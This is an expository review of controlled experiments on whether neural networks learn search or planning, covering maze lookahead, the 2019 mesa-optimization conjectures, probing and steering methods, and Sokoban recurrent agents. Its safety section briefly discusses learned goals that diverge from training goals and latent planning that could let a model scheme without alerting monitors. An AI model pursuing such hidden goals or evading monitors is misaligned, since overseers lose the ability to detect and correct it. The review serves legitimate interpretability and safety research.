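# Controlled experiments on when neural networks learn to search

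## What it would mean for a network to learn search

A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour through training. Its builders choose its size, a set of practice problems and a form of feedback, and an automatic procedure then adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs score well. Nobody specifies how the network should reach an answer. On mazes, sliding puzzles or chess, it can score well either by working out where several possible moves lead and choosing among them, or by applying rules of thumb to the current position. Researchers have trained small networks on such problems, changing one training condition at a time, and checked for anything like planning inside the networks.

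### One maze, three solutions

A six-room maze is enough to show the difference. Lines are open doors, the start is room D, and the exit is room F.

```
first maze           changed maze

A --- B --- C        A --- B --- C
|                    |           |
D --- E --- F        D --- E     F
```

A memorised table can solve the first maze. It lists the moves for every maze from training, and the entry for this one is "east, east". A heuristic can also solve it by always taking the open door to the room closest to the exit in a straight line, which gives E, then F. A search would follow both routes out of D, find that D–A–B–C stops at a wall while D–E–F reaches the exit, and take D–E–F. All three methods produce the same two moves, so this maze alone can't show which one a network is using.

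The table, the heuristic and the search behave differently on new mazes. If the start and the exit are swapped, the table has no entry for the problem and can only guess, while the heuristic and the search both go west twice and get out. In the changed maze, where the door between E and F is closed and a door between C and F is open, the table again can only guess. The heuristic leads into E, whose only door goes back to D, and from D it picks E again, so it loops forever. The search finds the path D–A–B–C–F, which starts by going north, away from the exit.

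If every training maze had contained an open direct route, the heuristic "move toward the exit" would have solved them all. A heuristic that scores well only because of a regularity like this in the training data is a shortcut, and only test mazes without that regularity will reveal it.

### Search, planning and lookahead

Search is computation that evaluates several candidate actions or plans and picks one. Planning means choosing the present action by forming and evaluating sequences of future actions, and search is one way to plan. A heuristic is a learned rule for picking an action from surface features, without evaluating what the action would lead to.

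Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, break planning into parts that an experimenter can look for: the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. A network that computed a perfect route internally and then ignored it would not count as planning. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, instead define planning by what an agent does. If a network imitates a planning program almost perfectly, they saw no good reason to exclude it because of its inner workings. The two definitions require different tests and can give different results for the same network.

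How much planning a problem demands depends on its lookahead, the number of steps that must be examined before the correct next step can be known. Saparov, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, give an exact version for networks of points joined by one-way links. Let P be the path from the start to the goal, and let the S_i be the paths that leave the start in other directions and never meet P. The lookahead is

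L = min{ |P|, max |S_i| },

where the bars count steps. There are two ways to settle the choice: follow the right path until it reaches the goal, or follow every wrong path until it gives out. In the first maze the right path has two steps and the wrong one has three, so L is 2. In the changed maze the route to the exit has grown to four steps, yet L has dropped to 1, because a single step into E rules that branch out. A long solution can therefore be an easy one in this sense, and experiments that vary only the length of the solution do not necessarily vary the need to look ahead.

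The branch factor is the number of alternatives at a choice point. With b alternatives at each of L steps, there are b^L sequences to tell apart. Two alternatives at each of ten steps give about a thousand sequences.

### The networks and their training

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output, with no written intermediate steps. What a network can compute in one forward pass depends on its design.

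Transformers, the design behind today's language models, read a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or symbols) and pass it through a stack of layers. In each layer, every position can gather information from other positions and then transform it. Each layer has its own weights, and information moves only upward. In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) conclude that the number of layers strictly limits how many steps can happen one after another. They also conclude that if an algorithm needs the same subroutine several times, such as one that scores a candidate move, training has to build it separately in each layer that uses it.

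A language model can get around the cap by writing intermediate reasoning before its answer, known as chain of thought, because it runs another forward pass for each new token. This helps less with search. Saparov and colleagues point out that a model writing out a path step by step must still avoid a wrong turn at each step, which in the worst case requires completing the search for the next step within one forward pass.

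Recurrent networks apply the same weights repeatedly, carrying an internal state from one round to the next. A subroutine learned once is available in every round, and the experimenter can add rounds. Guez and colleagues built their agents this way for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can make a level unsolvable with one bad push. Their best-known version has three layers that run three times before every move, giving nine sequential layers of computation.

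The simplest kind of feedback gives the network the correct answer to each training problem. Reinforcement learning gives it only rewards. The network, now usually called an agent, acts in an environment, and training makes actions more likely when the total later reward exceeds the agent's own estimate. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is at or just below 1, so more distant rewards usually count for less. Model-based agents are built with an explicit model of how the environment responds to actions, and usually with a planning algorithm written by a programmer. Model-free agents are built with neither, so if one plans, it learned to do so in training. Many of the experiments use model-free agents for this reason.

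### The 2019 conjectures

The question in its present form goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, even though it keeps water in a bottle, because the search was done by the person who designed it. A network that only looks up answers in a memorised table is not one either. Training is an optimizer because it searches over weights. When the trained network is also an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer.

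They then asked which conditions would make training produce one. Their answers were theoretical, and they expected the phenomenon mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. But most of the conditions they proposed correspond to something an experimenter can vary.

Their most developed argument concerns task diversity, the number and variety of distinct problems in training. Suppose training can do a fixed amount of selecting, P, measured in bits, where one bit cuts the remaining possibilities in half. Suppose there are N kinds of problem, each needing its own policy. Training can spend P on tuning rules for each kind, or spend part of it, f(x), on building a network that does x bits of searching for itself whenever it meets a problem. Each problem then benefits from a total of

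(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Tuning is divided among all N problems, while all of them share the same search. As a made-up example, suppose P = 1,000 and f(x) = 50x, so that each bit search delivers requires 50 bits of training. With 10 kinds of problem, pure tuning supplies 100 bits to each, while putting everything into search supplies 20. With 100 kinds, tuning supplies 10 and search still supplies 20. The two are equal at N = 50, and search supplies more beyond that. A network of fixed design should therefore switch from heuristics to search at some point as it is trained on more distinct problems.

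The argument is weak where it assumes that every problem needs a completely different policy. "Move toward the exit" works in many mazes, and training on a million more with open, direct routes would not displace that rule. Hubinger and colleagues concede that N is vague. An experiment has to increase the kind of variety that makes shared rules fail, and the number of training levels is an imperfect measure of that.

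A separate argument, based on compression, does not depend on diverse training. A general maze-solving procedure is shorter than a list of every turn through one very long maze, so training that favours short descriptions strongly enough could produce a general solver from a single maze. A penalty on computation at run time, by contrast, should favour heuristics worked out in advance. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expected search to do better in networks that can store intermediate results and keep computing, such as recurrent networks. They thought heuristics were favoured when training uses far more computation than running the network, as is usually the case. A testable prediction is that more sequential computation per decision, whether from extra layers or extra rounds, should make search more likely.

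They predicted that larger networks are more likely to contain a search algorithm because such networks can represent more algorithms. But a larger network has more room for a lookup table too, and they also note that limited size pushes training toward compressed solutions. An experiment that enlarges the network but keeps the training set small could produce either search or a lookup table and be consistent with what they wrote.

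They made no separate conjecture about horizon, meaning how far ahead a task requires the agent to look. Their closest remark is that search is attractive in chess and Go because those games are diverse and branching. By extension, long-horizon tasks should favour search, because surface features carry less information about the right move when it depends on events ten steps away. But long horizons also require more sequential computation, and they raise the issue that Hubinger and colleagues call reachability. Training changes a network in small steps, each of which has to improve performance. Half a search algorithm may bring no improvement, in which case training never reaches the full algorithm. This suggests that a curriculum with easy problems alongside or before the hard ones should matter a great deal, since a two-step search is useful on two-step problems and training can extend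 it from there.

### Why safety researchers care

In an unfamiliar maze, a heuristic tends to fail like the one above, which shuttled between D and E, whereas a search with the wrong goal navigates competently to the wrong place. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. During training, "reach doors" and "reach red things" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent may then navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door. They distinguish this mismatch between the learned goal and the training goal from a more basic problem, which is that a system might end up running a powerful search nobody intended.

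*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) gives such learned goals as its reason for studying a puzzle-playing network. In a December 2023 talk, *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, Garriga-Alonso called planning toward long-term goals the most likely source of existential risk that requires no human intervention, and complained that people had worried about it for years but done very little empirical work. Empirical work since then includes *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which presents a Sokoban network as proof that there are mesa-optimizers that act in an environment. The network's internal objective differs from its training reward, but the difference is harmless.

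Latent planning in language models also raises a concern about oversight, because it takes place in a network's internal activations, which developers cannot read the way they can read a chain of thought. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, note that it could let a model scheme without alerting external monitors.

Finding a search process might also be useful. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes that if a network contains a general search routine that stores its goal separately, engineers could overwrite the goal without damaging the network's ability to search. A commenter on the proposal doubted that networks will contain such routines, because a model limited to 10^15 operations cannot compare 10^100 plans. Most of the intelligence would therefore lie in the heuristics that decide which few plans to consider, and changing the goal would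 not change those heuristics.

### Is "search" well defined?

That exchange exposes the deeper difficulty of defining search, which was the focus of NicholasKees and janus's earlier essay. Everyone agrees that some textbook algorithms count, such as the tree search in chess programs, which generates candidate moves and scores them. People disagree about evolution. An image classifier narrows an enormous range of possible pictures down to one label, but few people would call that search. Human chess players clearly search without listing complete solutions. They group pieces into familiar patterns, or look for threats that any good plan must deal with. A network could do the same, and an experimenter who looked for candidate routes inside it would find none and wrongly conclude that it relies on heuristics.

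Hubinger had conceded in a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, that optimization is "notoriously difficult to define". A follow-up essay, *Searching for Searching for Search*, tried to define search broadly enough to cover all the accepted cases, but judged the resulting definition useless for identifying anything in a real network. It treats search and heuristics as ends of a continuum and suggests looking for component steps, such as evaluating or eliminating options. The maze rule shows why search and heuristics are hard to separate. Straight-line distance to the exit is the length of the shortest route if the walls are ignored, and A*, a standard search algorithm, uses the same estimate to decide which routes to explore first.

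The objection is right about negative results, because failing to find one form of search does not exclude the others. It is much weaker against positive results. A network that represents several routes, drops those that hit walls, and changes its move when an experimenter alters the stored route meets any reasonable definition of search, even if borderline cases remain unclear. Definitions for language models are less settled. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) still uses both a weak definition, which requires that the activations contain information compatible with a plan, and a strict one, which requires that the model use that information.

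### Why small puzzles

NicholasKees and janus recommended training networks on "searchy" problems such as mazes and chess, where good performance seems to require considering possible futures. With a puzzle, the experimenter knows every correct answer, can set exactly how far ahead the network must look, and can retrain from scratch with one condition changed. Saparov and colleagues add that generating unlimited, balanced problems gives an estimate of how well a network design can perform at best, because scarce or unbalanced data can't explain a failure.

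Whether the lessons carry over to large models is disputed. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a reply to the 2022 essay, predicts that real networks will resemble a chess grandmaster with one second per move, who relies on heuristics shaped by years of slower calculation. On that view, large models combine many partial methods, and studying toy networks may reveal little about them. The reply also makes a prediction that small experiments can test, that networks trained on mazes, chess or small optimization problems will not solve them by applying one procedure over and over.

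## How the experiments are designed and how planning is certified

An experiment that changes one training condition and then tests for planning can mislead if the networks differ in more than that condition, or if a network that does not plan can pass the test.

### Unequal practice

Experimenters often can't change only one thing at a time. For example, when they vary the number of tasks, they can hold either total training or training per task constant, but not both. With a fixed number of training steps, a network that learns sixteen tasks sees half as many examples of each as a network that learns eight. Training the sixteen-task network for twice as many steps would equalise the examples per task, but it would also double that network's total training.

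In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on nested sets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 integer tasks, such as addition, finding remainders and adding one. They trained every network for 20,000 steps, then gave it twenty examples of a new task, subtracting one, and measured how well it had learned the task. Average accuracy was 0.27% after four training tasks and 72.24% after eight, which looks like a large benefit from variety.

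But the set of eight included "add one", the task most similar to the new task, and the set of four did not. When Meng and colleagues removed "add one" from the eight, accuracy fell to 16.62%, so most of the benefit seems to have come from that task. Going from eight tasks to sixteen also lowered accuracy, to 21.02%. To test whether this was because the networks had less practice on each task, they trained sixteen-task networks for twice as long, so that practice per task matched the eight-task networks. Accuracy rose to 36.12%, so having less practice per task accounts for some of the drop but less than half.

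The controls also have flaws. Removing a task leaves more training for the other seven, and results varied widely among the three runs of each condition. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training adjustment, can also distort a comparison. In a companion experiment on permutations (reorderings of a list), networks with previous training did no better on new tasks than networks without it when the two groups used different learning rates. When the rates were equal, previous training improved performance by 11.71 percentage points at the lower rate and 2.96 at the higher one.

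None of these tasks requires looking ahead, and Meng and colleagues did not test for search, but their controls would work just as well for mazes. An experiment that adds new kinds of maze needs one run with equal practice on each kind and another that leaves out the kind most similar to the test mazes.

### Shortcuts, hidden curricula, computation and luck

Randomly generated problems tend to be easy. Saparov and colleagues found that most of their random graphs had a lookahead of only 1 or 2, and larger lookaheads became exponentially rarer. A network trained on these graphs did badly at a lookahead of 5, even though its training had included some examples of that size. Saparov and colleagues therefore wrote a generator that makes every lookahead equally common and removes the patterns that heuristics could exploit.

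Training on problems with different lookaheads creates a hidden curriculum, because the network can learn a short search first and then extend it. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) removed this curriculum by training each network on problems of a single depth. Its small transformer learned to look at most three steps ahead, while earlier networks with mixed training had managed at least fifteen. Raising the maximum lookahead in a mixed training set therefore also lengthens the curriculum of easier problems.

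Larger networks can compute more than smaller ones as well as store more. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a construction in which every layer beyond the second doubles how far a transformer can look ahead before each move. If a shallow network fails where a deep one succeeds, the shallow one may have had too few layers to fit the search, rather than having settled on a heuristic it could have avoided. When Saparov and colleagues trained networks to write out a search step by step, the larger ones needed fewer examples but more computation in total, so size helps if the number of examples is fixed and hurts if the computing budget is fixed.

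Two training runs that differ only in their seed, the number that sets the random starting weights, can produce networks with different abilities. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than any in training. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that had learned a general method and one that had not. The share of successful runs grew gradually with size, but a plot of one run per size could show either a sudden jump or a smooth rise. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in language models in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, which compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, all ten runs succeeded at each of the two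 largest sizes, but some runs at smaller sizes never did.

Suppose that 30% of runs learn to search under either of two training conditions. With one run per condition, one will succeed and the other fail 42% of the time, and the experimenter will report an effect that does not exist. It is safer to train many seeds and report the fraction that succeed, as Saparov and colleagues did with fourteen seeds for each graph size.

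### What behaviour alone can establish

The weakest sign of planning is success on problems that have no shortcut. Xu and colleagues used star graphs, in which several branches of equal length extend from a central start and one of them ends at the goal. The network has to name the first point on the correct branch. All the branches look alike from the centre, so a rule that looks only at the start's neighbours can do no better than guess. Because 50% accuracy is no better than guessing with two branches but far better with ten, Xu and colleagues rescaled accuracy so that 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect. They also set a strict threshold for statistical significance and excluded branches of two points, where the answer is the point attached to the goal.

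Such a task rules out only the shortcuts that its designer thought of. Success also doesn't show what kind of computation the network used instead. On a star graph, for example, a network can start at the goal and follow the links backwards. This takes several steps of computation, but there is only one way to go at each point, so the network never has to compare alternatives.

Extrapolation, meaning success on problems larger or harder than any in training, is better evidence because a network cannot achieve it with a memorised table. Saparov and colleagues trained a network on lookaheads up to 12 and found that it also handled 13 and 14, but nothing beyond. The network should be compared with simple rules on the same larger problems, since some of those rules extrapolate perfectly. Dead-end filling, for example, repeatedly closes off every maze square that has only one way out until a single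 route is left. It works in a maze of any size that has one route, without comparing routes. A failure to extrapolate does not rule out search either, because a larger problem may need more layers than the network has.

A third behavioural test gives the network thinking steps, which are extra computation before it must act. Bush and colleagues made their Sokoban agent stand still for the first five steps of a level, which gave it fifteen additional rounds of computation, and counted how many more levels it solved than when it moved at once. A memorised table or a one-step rule would gain nothing from waiting. But a recurrent network that passes information between neighbouring squares needs several rounds to link a box to a distant target, so it might improve with extra time even if it doesn't plan. A better test would use boards of equal size and check whether the gain is larger on levels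 that require more lookahead. Bush and colleagues treated the gain as "planning-like behavior" that might have another cause, and then examined the agent's internals.

### Reading plans with linear probes

A probe is a small classifier that an experimenter trains on another network's activations. The experimenter freezes the network, runs it on many problems, and records its activations h together with the fact of interest y. In Sokoban, y might be the direction in which a box will next leave a certain square, which the experimenter learns by letting the agent finish the level. The probe then learns to predict y from h. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the form of a linear probe as

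ŷ = g(Wh + b),

where training sets the weights W and the constant b, and g turns the result into a prediction. The formula is deliberately simple, because a powerful probe could work out the answer for itself from a description of the board. Bush and colleagues' smallest probes had 160 adjustable numbers.

A probe's score means little without a baseline. Bush and colleagues trained the same probes on the raw board to see how much of the future could be predicted from the puzzle alone. A control task, in which the probe learns arbitrary labels, can also serve as a baseline. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes selectivity, the difference between the probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task.

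An untrained network is also a useful comparison. Meng and colleagues used probes to read properties of permutations that their networks had not trained on. Probes on a network with random weights explained 0.215 of the variation. The share was 0.207 after training on one task and 0.301 after sixteen. This rise may be evidence that variety in training enriches what a network represents, but most of the 0.301 required no training.

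### Why decoding a future action does not show planning

Even a probe that beats its baselines may not have detected a plan. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. When the model has just written 4, a probe can predict that 10 will come three numbers later, because the current number determines all the later ones. But the model can produce the sequence by adding two each time, without representing 10 in advance.

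The same can happen in a maze. An agent that always takes the open door nearest the exit follows a predictable route, so a probe may be able to predict moves the agent has not yet computed from activations that encode its position and the nearby doors. A raw-input baseline catches the number example, since a probe given only the current number would do equally well. The baseline is less reliable in the maze, where a network might process the layout to help choose its next move and, as a side effect, make later moves easier to decode.

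A second problem is that a network may hold information it never uses. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with any answer. Probes still recovered tense from a network trained on this version with about 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. They did equally well on a network trained on the same amount of data with mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the word representations that the networks started with. In a separate artificial task, probes recovered a property above chance even when it was random noise with respect to the task.

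Sometimes a network encodes the right answer but outputs a wrong one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe found the correct answer with 73.9% accuracy on trials where the model had answered incorrectly.

Even a linear probe can detect information that the network does not use, because keeping the probe simple limits only what the probe can compute. Some researchers have argued that linear probes, unlike complex ones, reveal features the network does use, and the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) discusses this view. Probes still help researchers study planning, because experimenters can use them to find where a plan might be and what to change to test it.

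### Changing the activations

A causal intervention changes internal activations to see whether behaviour changes as predicted. In activation patching, the experimenter runs the network on two problems, saves some activations from the second run, and pastes them into a repeat of the first. In the two six-room mazes from earlier, the shortest route starts east in the first and north in the second. If pasting activations from the second maze makes the agent go north in the first, those activations influence its choice. Pasting all of them would trivially copy the choice, so smaller patches are more informative. A patch that contains only "go north" would also make the agent go north, so the experimenter should look for effects on moves several steps later.

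Hanna and Ameisen used patching to test whether language models plan ahead in stories. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence introducing a new animal. For Llama-3 8B, probes predicted the animal before the sentence began, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). They then replaced all the activations at the last position of the prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to the other animal in fewer than 10% of cases. This is strong evidence that the information the probes detected was not a plan controlling the story, but it is not conclusive, because the models could still attend to earlier positions in the original prompt, which may also have held relevant information.

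Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations instead of copying them from another run:

h′ = h + αw,

where w is the direction and α sets the strength. Bush and colleagues used the directions from their probes to make the Sokoban agent take a longer route than it normally would. They compared the results with random directions of similar size. The comparison was necessary, because on some levels random directions also produced the longer route about a third of the time, though the probes' directions did so far more often.

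The position where steering works can be as misleading as the success rate. Anthropic had concluded that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it, partly because steering worked only at the preceding line break. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, ran a similar test on four much smaller open models. Steering again worked at a single position, but it was at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyme. Random features also had their largest effects there, so the pattern partly reflects where steering with any feature has the most effect. In two of the seven set-ups, though, the rhyme features had much larger effects than random ones. Jacopin also replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with another rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin takes this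 as a limit on how far the Claude result extends to small models, and does not claim to refute it.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) use stricter criteria in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They count a case as planning only if an internal feature points to a word the model has not yet written, and suppressing that feature removes the word, changes the next word the model writes and changes at least one word in between. If suppression works only right before the word appears, they call it improvisation. They leave a case undecided when the word already occurs in the prompt, or when steering turns the output into nonsense, since damage to a network can look like the loss of a plan. Hanna and Ameisen also require a planned word to shape the text leading up to it.

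Even with better controls, editing a stored route can show only that the route guides action, not that the network evaluated it. Suppose an agent uses the rule "move toward the exit" to choose its next three moves, stores them, and follows them. Editing the stored moves would change its behaviour, even though the agent never evaluated anything. To show evaluation, an experimenter also has to show that the network drops or revises a route because of where it leads, for example after a wall appears across it.

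### Reconstructing the algorithm

The strongest evidence is an account of how the network gets from the problem to the answer. Saparov and colleagues built such an account of their graph-searching transformers for each of 2,000 problems. They first changed the strength of each attention link, which carries information from one position to another, to find the links that affected the answer. Next they altered parts of the input to see what information each of those links depended on. They then joined the links into a chain from input to output and checked whether it matched a proposed search algorithm. They found the algorithm in trained networks but not in an untrained one.

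A reconstruction can still be biased towards the hypothesis it tests. Saparov and colleagues discarded links that did not fit the proposed algorithm, so a match shows that the algorithm's steps are present but does not rule out other methods working alongside them. They acknowledge that the network may also use heuristics on some problems. Their account is more convincing because it helps explain why the network could not go much beyond the lookaheads it had practised. The network combined its partial results less efficiently than it could have, and training never penalised this. The method also needs a great many forward passes and has so far suited only small networks.

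The table ranks the signatures from weakest to strongest. The order assumes that each study uses the right baseline, since a careful extrapolation test is stronger evidence than steering with no random control.

| Signature | Baseline it needs | What could pass without planning |
|---|---|---|
| Success where no shortcut exists | Guessing rate for that number of options | A shortcut the designer missed; following links back from the goal |
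| Extrapolation | Simple rules on the same larger problems | A rule that works at any size, such as dead-end filling |
| Gains from thinking steps | The same network acting at once | Slow spread of information across the board |
| Plans readable by linear probes | Probes on the raw input and on an untrained network | Predictable behaviour; information the network never uses |
| Causal interventions | Random changes of equal size | Direct pushes on the output; damage to the network; a stored route that came from a heuristic |
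| Reconstruction of the algorithm | The same analysis of an untrained network | A partial match that leaves out heuristics working alongside |

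## Sokoban agents trained on more levels and with larger networks

In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained agents on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and varied the number of training levels and the network size.

### The puzzle and its rewards

Each level is a 10×10 grid with a wall around the edge, four boxes and four targets. The player pushes a box by walking into it, if the square behind the box is free, but can't pull. A box in a corner can't be moved, and a box against an outer wall can only slide along it. If the corner isn't a target, or the wall has no target along it, the level can no longer be solved, although the player can keep walking until the limit of 120 steps. The order of pushes matters because a box on its target may block the only path to another target. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so in practice no known method solves every large level quickly.

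Racanière, Weber and colleagues set up this version of Sokoban in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Their program generated a new level for every episode, so memorising levels did not help. Their ordinary model-free agents solved fewer than 60% of levels after a billion steps. Guez and colleagues used the same generator but saved the levels in fixed sets, which let them control how many different levels an agent saw.

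The agent earns 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing one off, earns 10 for finishing the level and loses 0.01 per step. Finishing a four-box level in 30 steps earns 4 + 10 − 0.3 = 13.7. An agent that quickly places three boxes, traps the fourth and wanders until time runs out at 120 steps earns 3 − 1.2 = 1.8. The small rewards help an untrained agent learn to push boxes onto targets, but they also favour hasty pushes that can make a level unsolvable.

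### The DRC agent

The agent's network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. An LSTM is a standard recurrent network with learned gates that control how much of its memory it keeps or overwrites. A ConvLSTM arranges that memory like the board, with 32 numbers for each square. To update a square's memory, a layer combines it with the current picture and the memory of the neighbouring squares. Every square also receives a summary of the whole board, so distant information does not have to travel one square at a time.

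DRC(D,N) has D layers, each with its own weights, and runs the whole stack N times before every move. If f is one run through the stack, i is the encoded picture and s is the memory left over from the previous move, then DRC(3,3) computes

s′ = f(f(f(s, i), i), i)

and chooses its move from the result. It then carries s′ into the next move. DRC(3,3) makes nine layer updates per move, or 270 over a 30-move level, while DRC(1,1) makes one per move. Both are model-free.

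Guez and colleagues looked for three behaviours they would expect from a planner: solving unfamiliar levels, learning from few examples and making good use of extra time.

### 1,000, 10,000 or 900,000 levels

Guez and colleagues trained a small network, DRC(1,1), and a larger one, DRC(3,3), on 1,000, 10,000 or 900,000 levels and tested all six combinations on the same unseen levels. The generalization gap is the percentage of training levels solved minus the percentage of test levels solved. With 10,000 training levels, the gap was 33.5 percentage points for the small network and 6.5 for the large one. The large network also solved more test levels and had a smaller gap at the other two set sizes. They found a similar pattern in Boxworld, a puzzle about opening coloured boxes in the right order, with roughly 800, 5,000 and 22,000 levels.

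The larger network therefore did not use its extra capacity to store a lookup table, which fits Hubinger and colleagues' conjecture that larger networks are more likely to contain a general algorithm.

The networks trained on 1,000 levels also did worse on their own training levels than networks trained on larger sets did on theirs. Lack of practice can't be the reason, because the main training runs lasted a billion steps, which is at least 8 million episodes. That allows more than 8,000 attempts per level with 1,000 levels, but only about nine with 900,000.

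Guez and colleagues blame exploration. A network that receives correct answers can memorise 1,000 solutions, but an agent that receives only rewards has to find a solution by chance before it can memorise it. They believe that a large set of levels works as a natural curriculum, in which success on easier levels prepares the agent for harder ones.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a random sample of 1,000 levels should contain about the same share of easy ones as the full set. The explanation holds only if the agent learns something different from a few easy levels than from many, perhaps because it memorises the few and learns nothing it can use on other levels. Guez and colleagues could have tested this by adding easy levels to the set of 1,000, but they did not report doing so.

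Small training sets can also hurt training performance when a network doesn't have to explore. *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (2025) describes transformers that learned from a fixed set of action sequences which actions are possible in a block-stacking world. One design was less accurate on its own training data when the dataset was smaller. The proposed explanation is that varied data makes training less likely to get stuck on a poor solution. Another design reached perfect planning accuracy with only 1,000 sequences. So the Sokoban result may reflect how hard this kind of network is to train as well as how hard it is to find rewards.

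The gap also cannot show whether an agent uses search or heuristics, since both can carry over to new levels. Because every level came from the same generator, going from 10,000 levels to 900,000 adds more examples of the same kind of problem. The larger set may still make heuristics less successful in training, because it contains more exceptions to any given rule, but nobody measured how many.

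### Weights, layers or repeats

DRC(3,3) has about 300,000 more weights than DRC(1,1), an increase of only 17% by Guez and colleagues' count. It also uses about three times as much computation and makes nine layer updates in sequence instead of one, so "larger" describes it only loosely. Any of these differences could explain its smaller generalization gap.

A separate comparison used the full training set and networks that all made nine layer updates per move. DRC(9,1), with nine layers and no repeats, learned more slowly at first than DRC(3,3) but finished at a similar level. DRC(1,9), which runs a single layer nine times and has no more weights than DRC(1,1), did worse than both. Repeating a single layer was therefore not enough to match them. Bush and colleagues later trained one DRC(9,1) agent and one DRC(1,9) agent for 100 million steps each. The DRC(9,1) agent solved 94.2% of unseen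 levels, compared with 84.9% for the DRC(1,9) agent.

On a set of harder levels, DRC(9,1) overtook DRC(3,3), solving 94% after a billion steps compared with 91.5%. On the hardest set, DRC(9,1) solved 80% in under 48 minutes. A hand-written tree search that used a DRC(1,1) to suggest moves solved 94% of that set but took ten hours.

The networks in these comparisons still differ in their number of weights, because each extra layer adds about 145,000. Guez and colleagues also did not train DRC(9,1) or DRC(1,9) on the smaller level sets. Training DRC(1,9) on 10,000 levels would have been especially useful, because it would have shown whether extra computation narrows the generalization gap when the number of weights is fixed.

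Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, ran a cleaner test of depth. They gave all the networks in a comparison approximately the same amount of computation per move,

W ≈ L · E · C(d),

where L is the number of layers, E is the number of blocks working side by side in each layer, and C(d) is the cost of a block of width d. A network with fewer layers could therefore have more blocks or wider ones. They trained one group of Sokoban agents to carry memory from move to move and another group to start afresh each time.

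At the smallest budget, the best agents with memory had four layers, and the best without memory had eight and still scored much worse. At the largest budget, agents with memory stopped benefiting from extra layers between two and four, while agents without memory were still improving at sixteen. Larger budgets helped both groups at every depth. Depth and total computation therefore both matter, but an agent that can continue its computation during later moves needs fewer layers per move. This is consistent with probes for planned moves, in which a two-layer agent started with less complete plans than a four-layer agent but caught up within a few moves.

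Repetition worked much better in *Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026). Its agent runs one transformer block repeatedly until its choice of move settles. Trained on the same 900,000 levels, it solved about twice as many puzzles as a transformer with separate weights for each layer and sixteen times as many weights overall. This does not directly contradict the poor result for DRC(1,9), because a transformer can combine information from anywhere on the board in one round, and the looped agent can also vary its number of rounds.

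### Comparison with other networks

Guez and colleagues compared DRC(3,3) with general-purpose networks and with networks whose structure imitates a planning algorithm. The table gives the percentage of unseen levels each network solved after 20 million and after a billion steps of training.

| Network | Design | 20 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Memory arranged like the board | 80 | 99 |
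| ResNet | Many layers with shortcut connections, no memory | 14 | 96 |
| CNN | Plain image-processing layers, no memory | 25 | 92 |
| I2A | Learned simulator that imagines future moves | 21 | 84 |
| LSTM(3,3) | Memory without a board layout | 5 | 74 |
| ATreeC | Layers arranged as a search tree | 1 | 57 |
| VIN | Layers that imitate a route-planning algorithm | 12 | 56 |

The networks built to imitate planning did worse than the general-purpose image networks. I2A had reached 90% in the 2017 paper, but with a new level in every episode and a simulator trained in advance. The LSTM had the same numbers of layers and repeats as DRC(3,3), so its low score shows how much the board-shaped memory helps. Guez and colleagues describe their network as having only a weak built-in bias. That is fair about planning, but the network's layout suits a puzzle in which every push affects neighbouring squares.

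The ResNet has no memory but solved 96% of the levels, so a high score alone is not evidence of repeated computation over time. Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, rebuilt both networks for *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* and counted 3.1 million weights in the ResNet and 1.3 million in DRC(3,3). The original paper lists 52.6 million and 2.0 million, which would mean that DRC(3,3) beat a network more than 25 times its size. Guez and colleagues confirmed to the FAR.AI researchers that some of the published counts were typographical errors.

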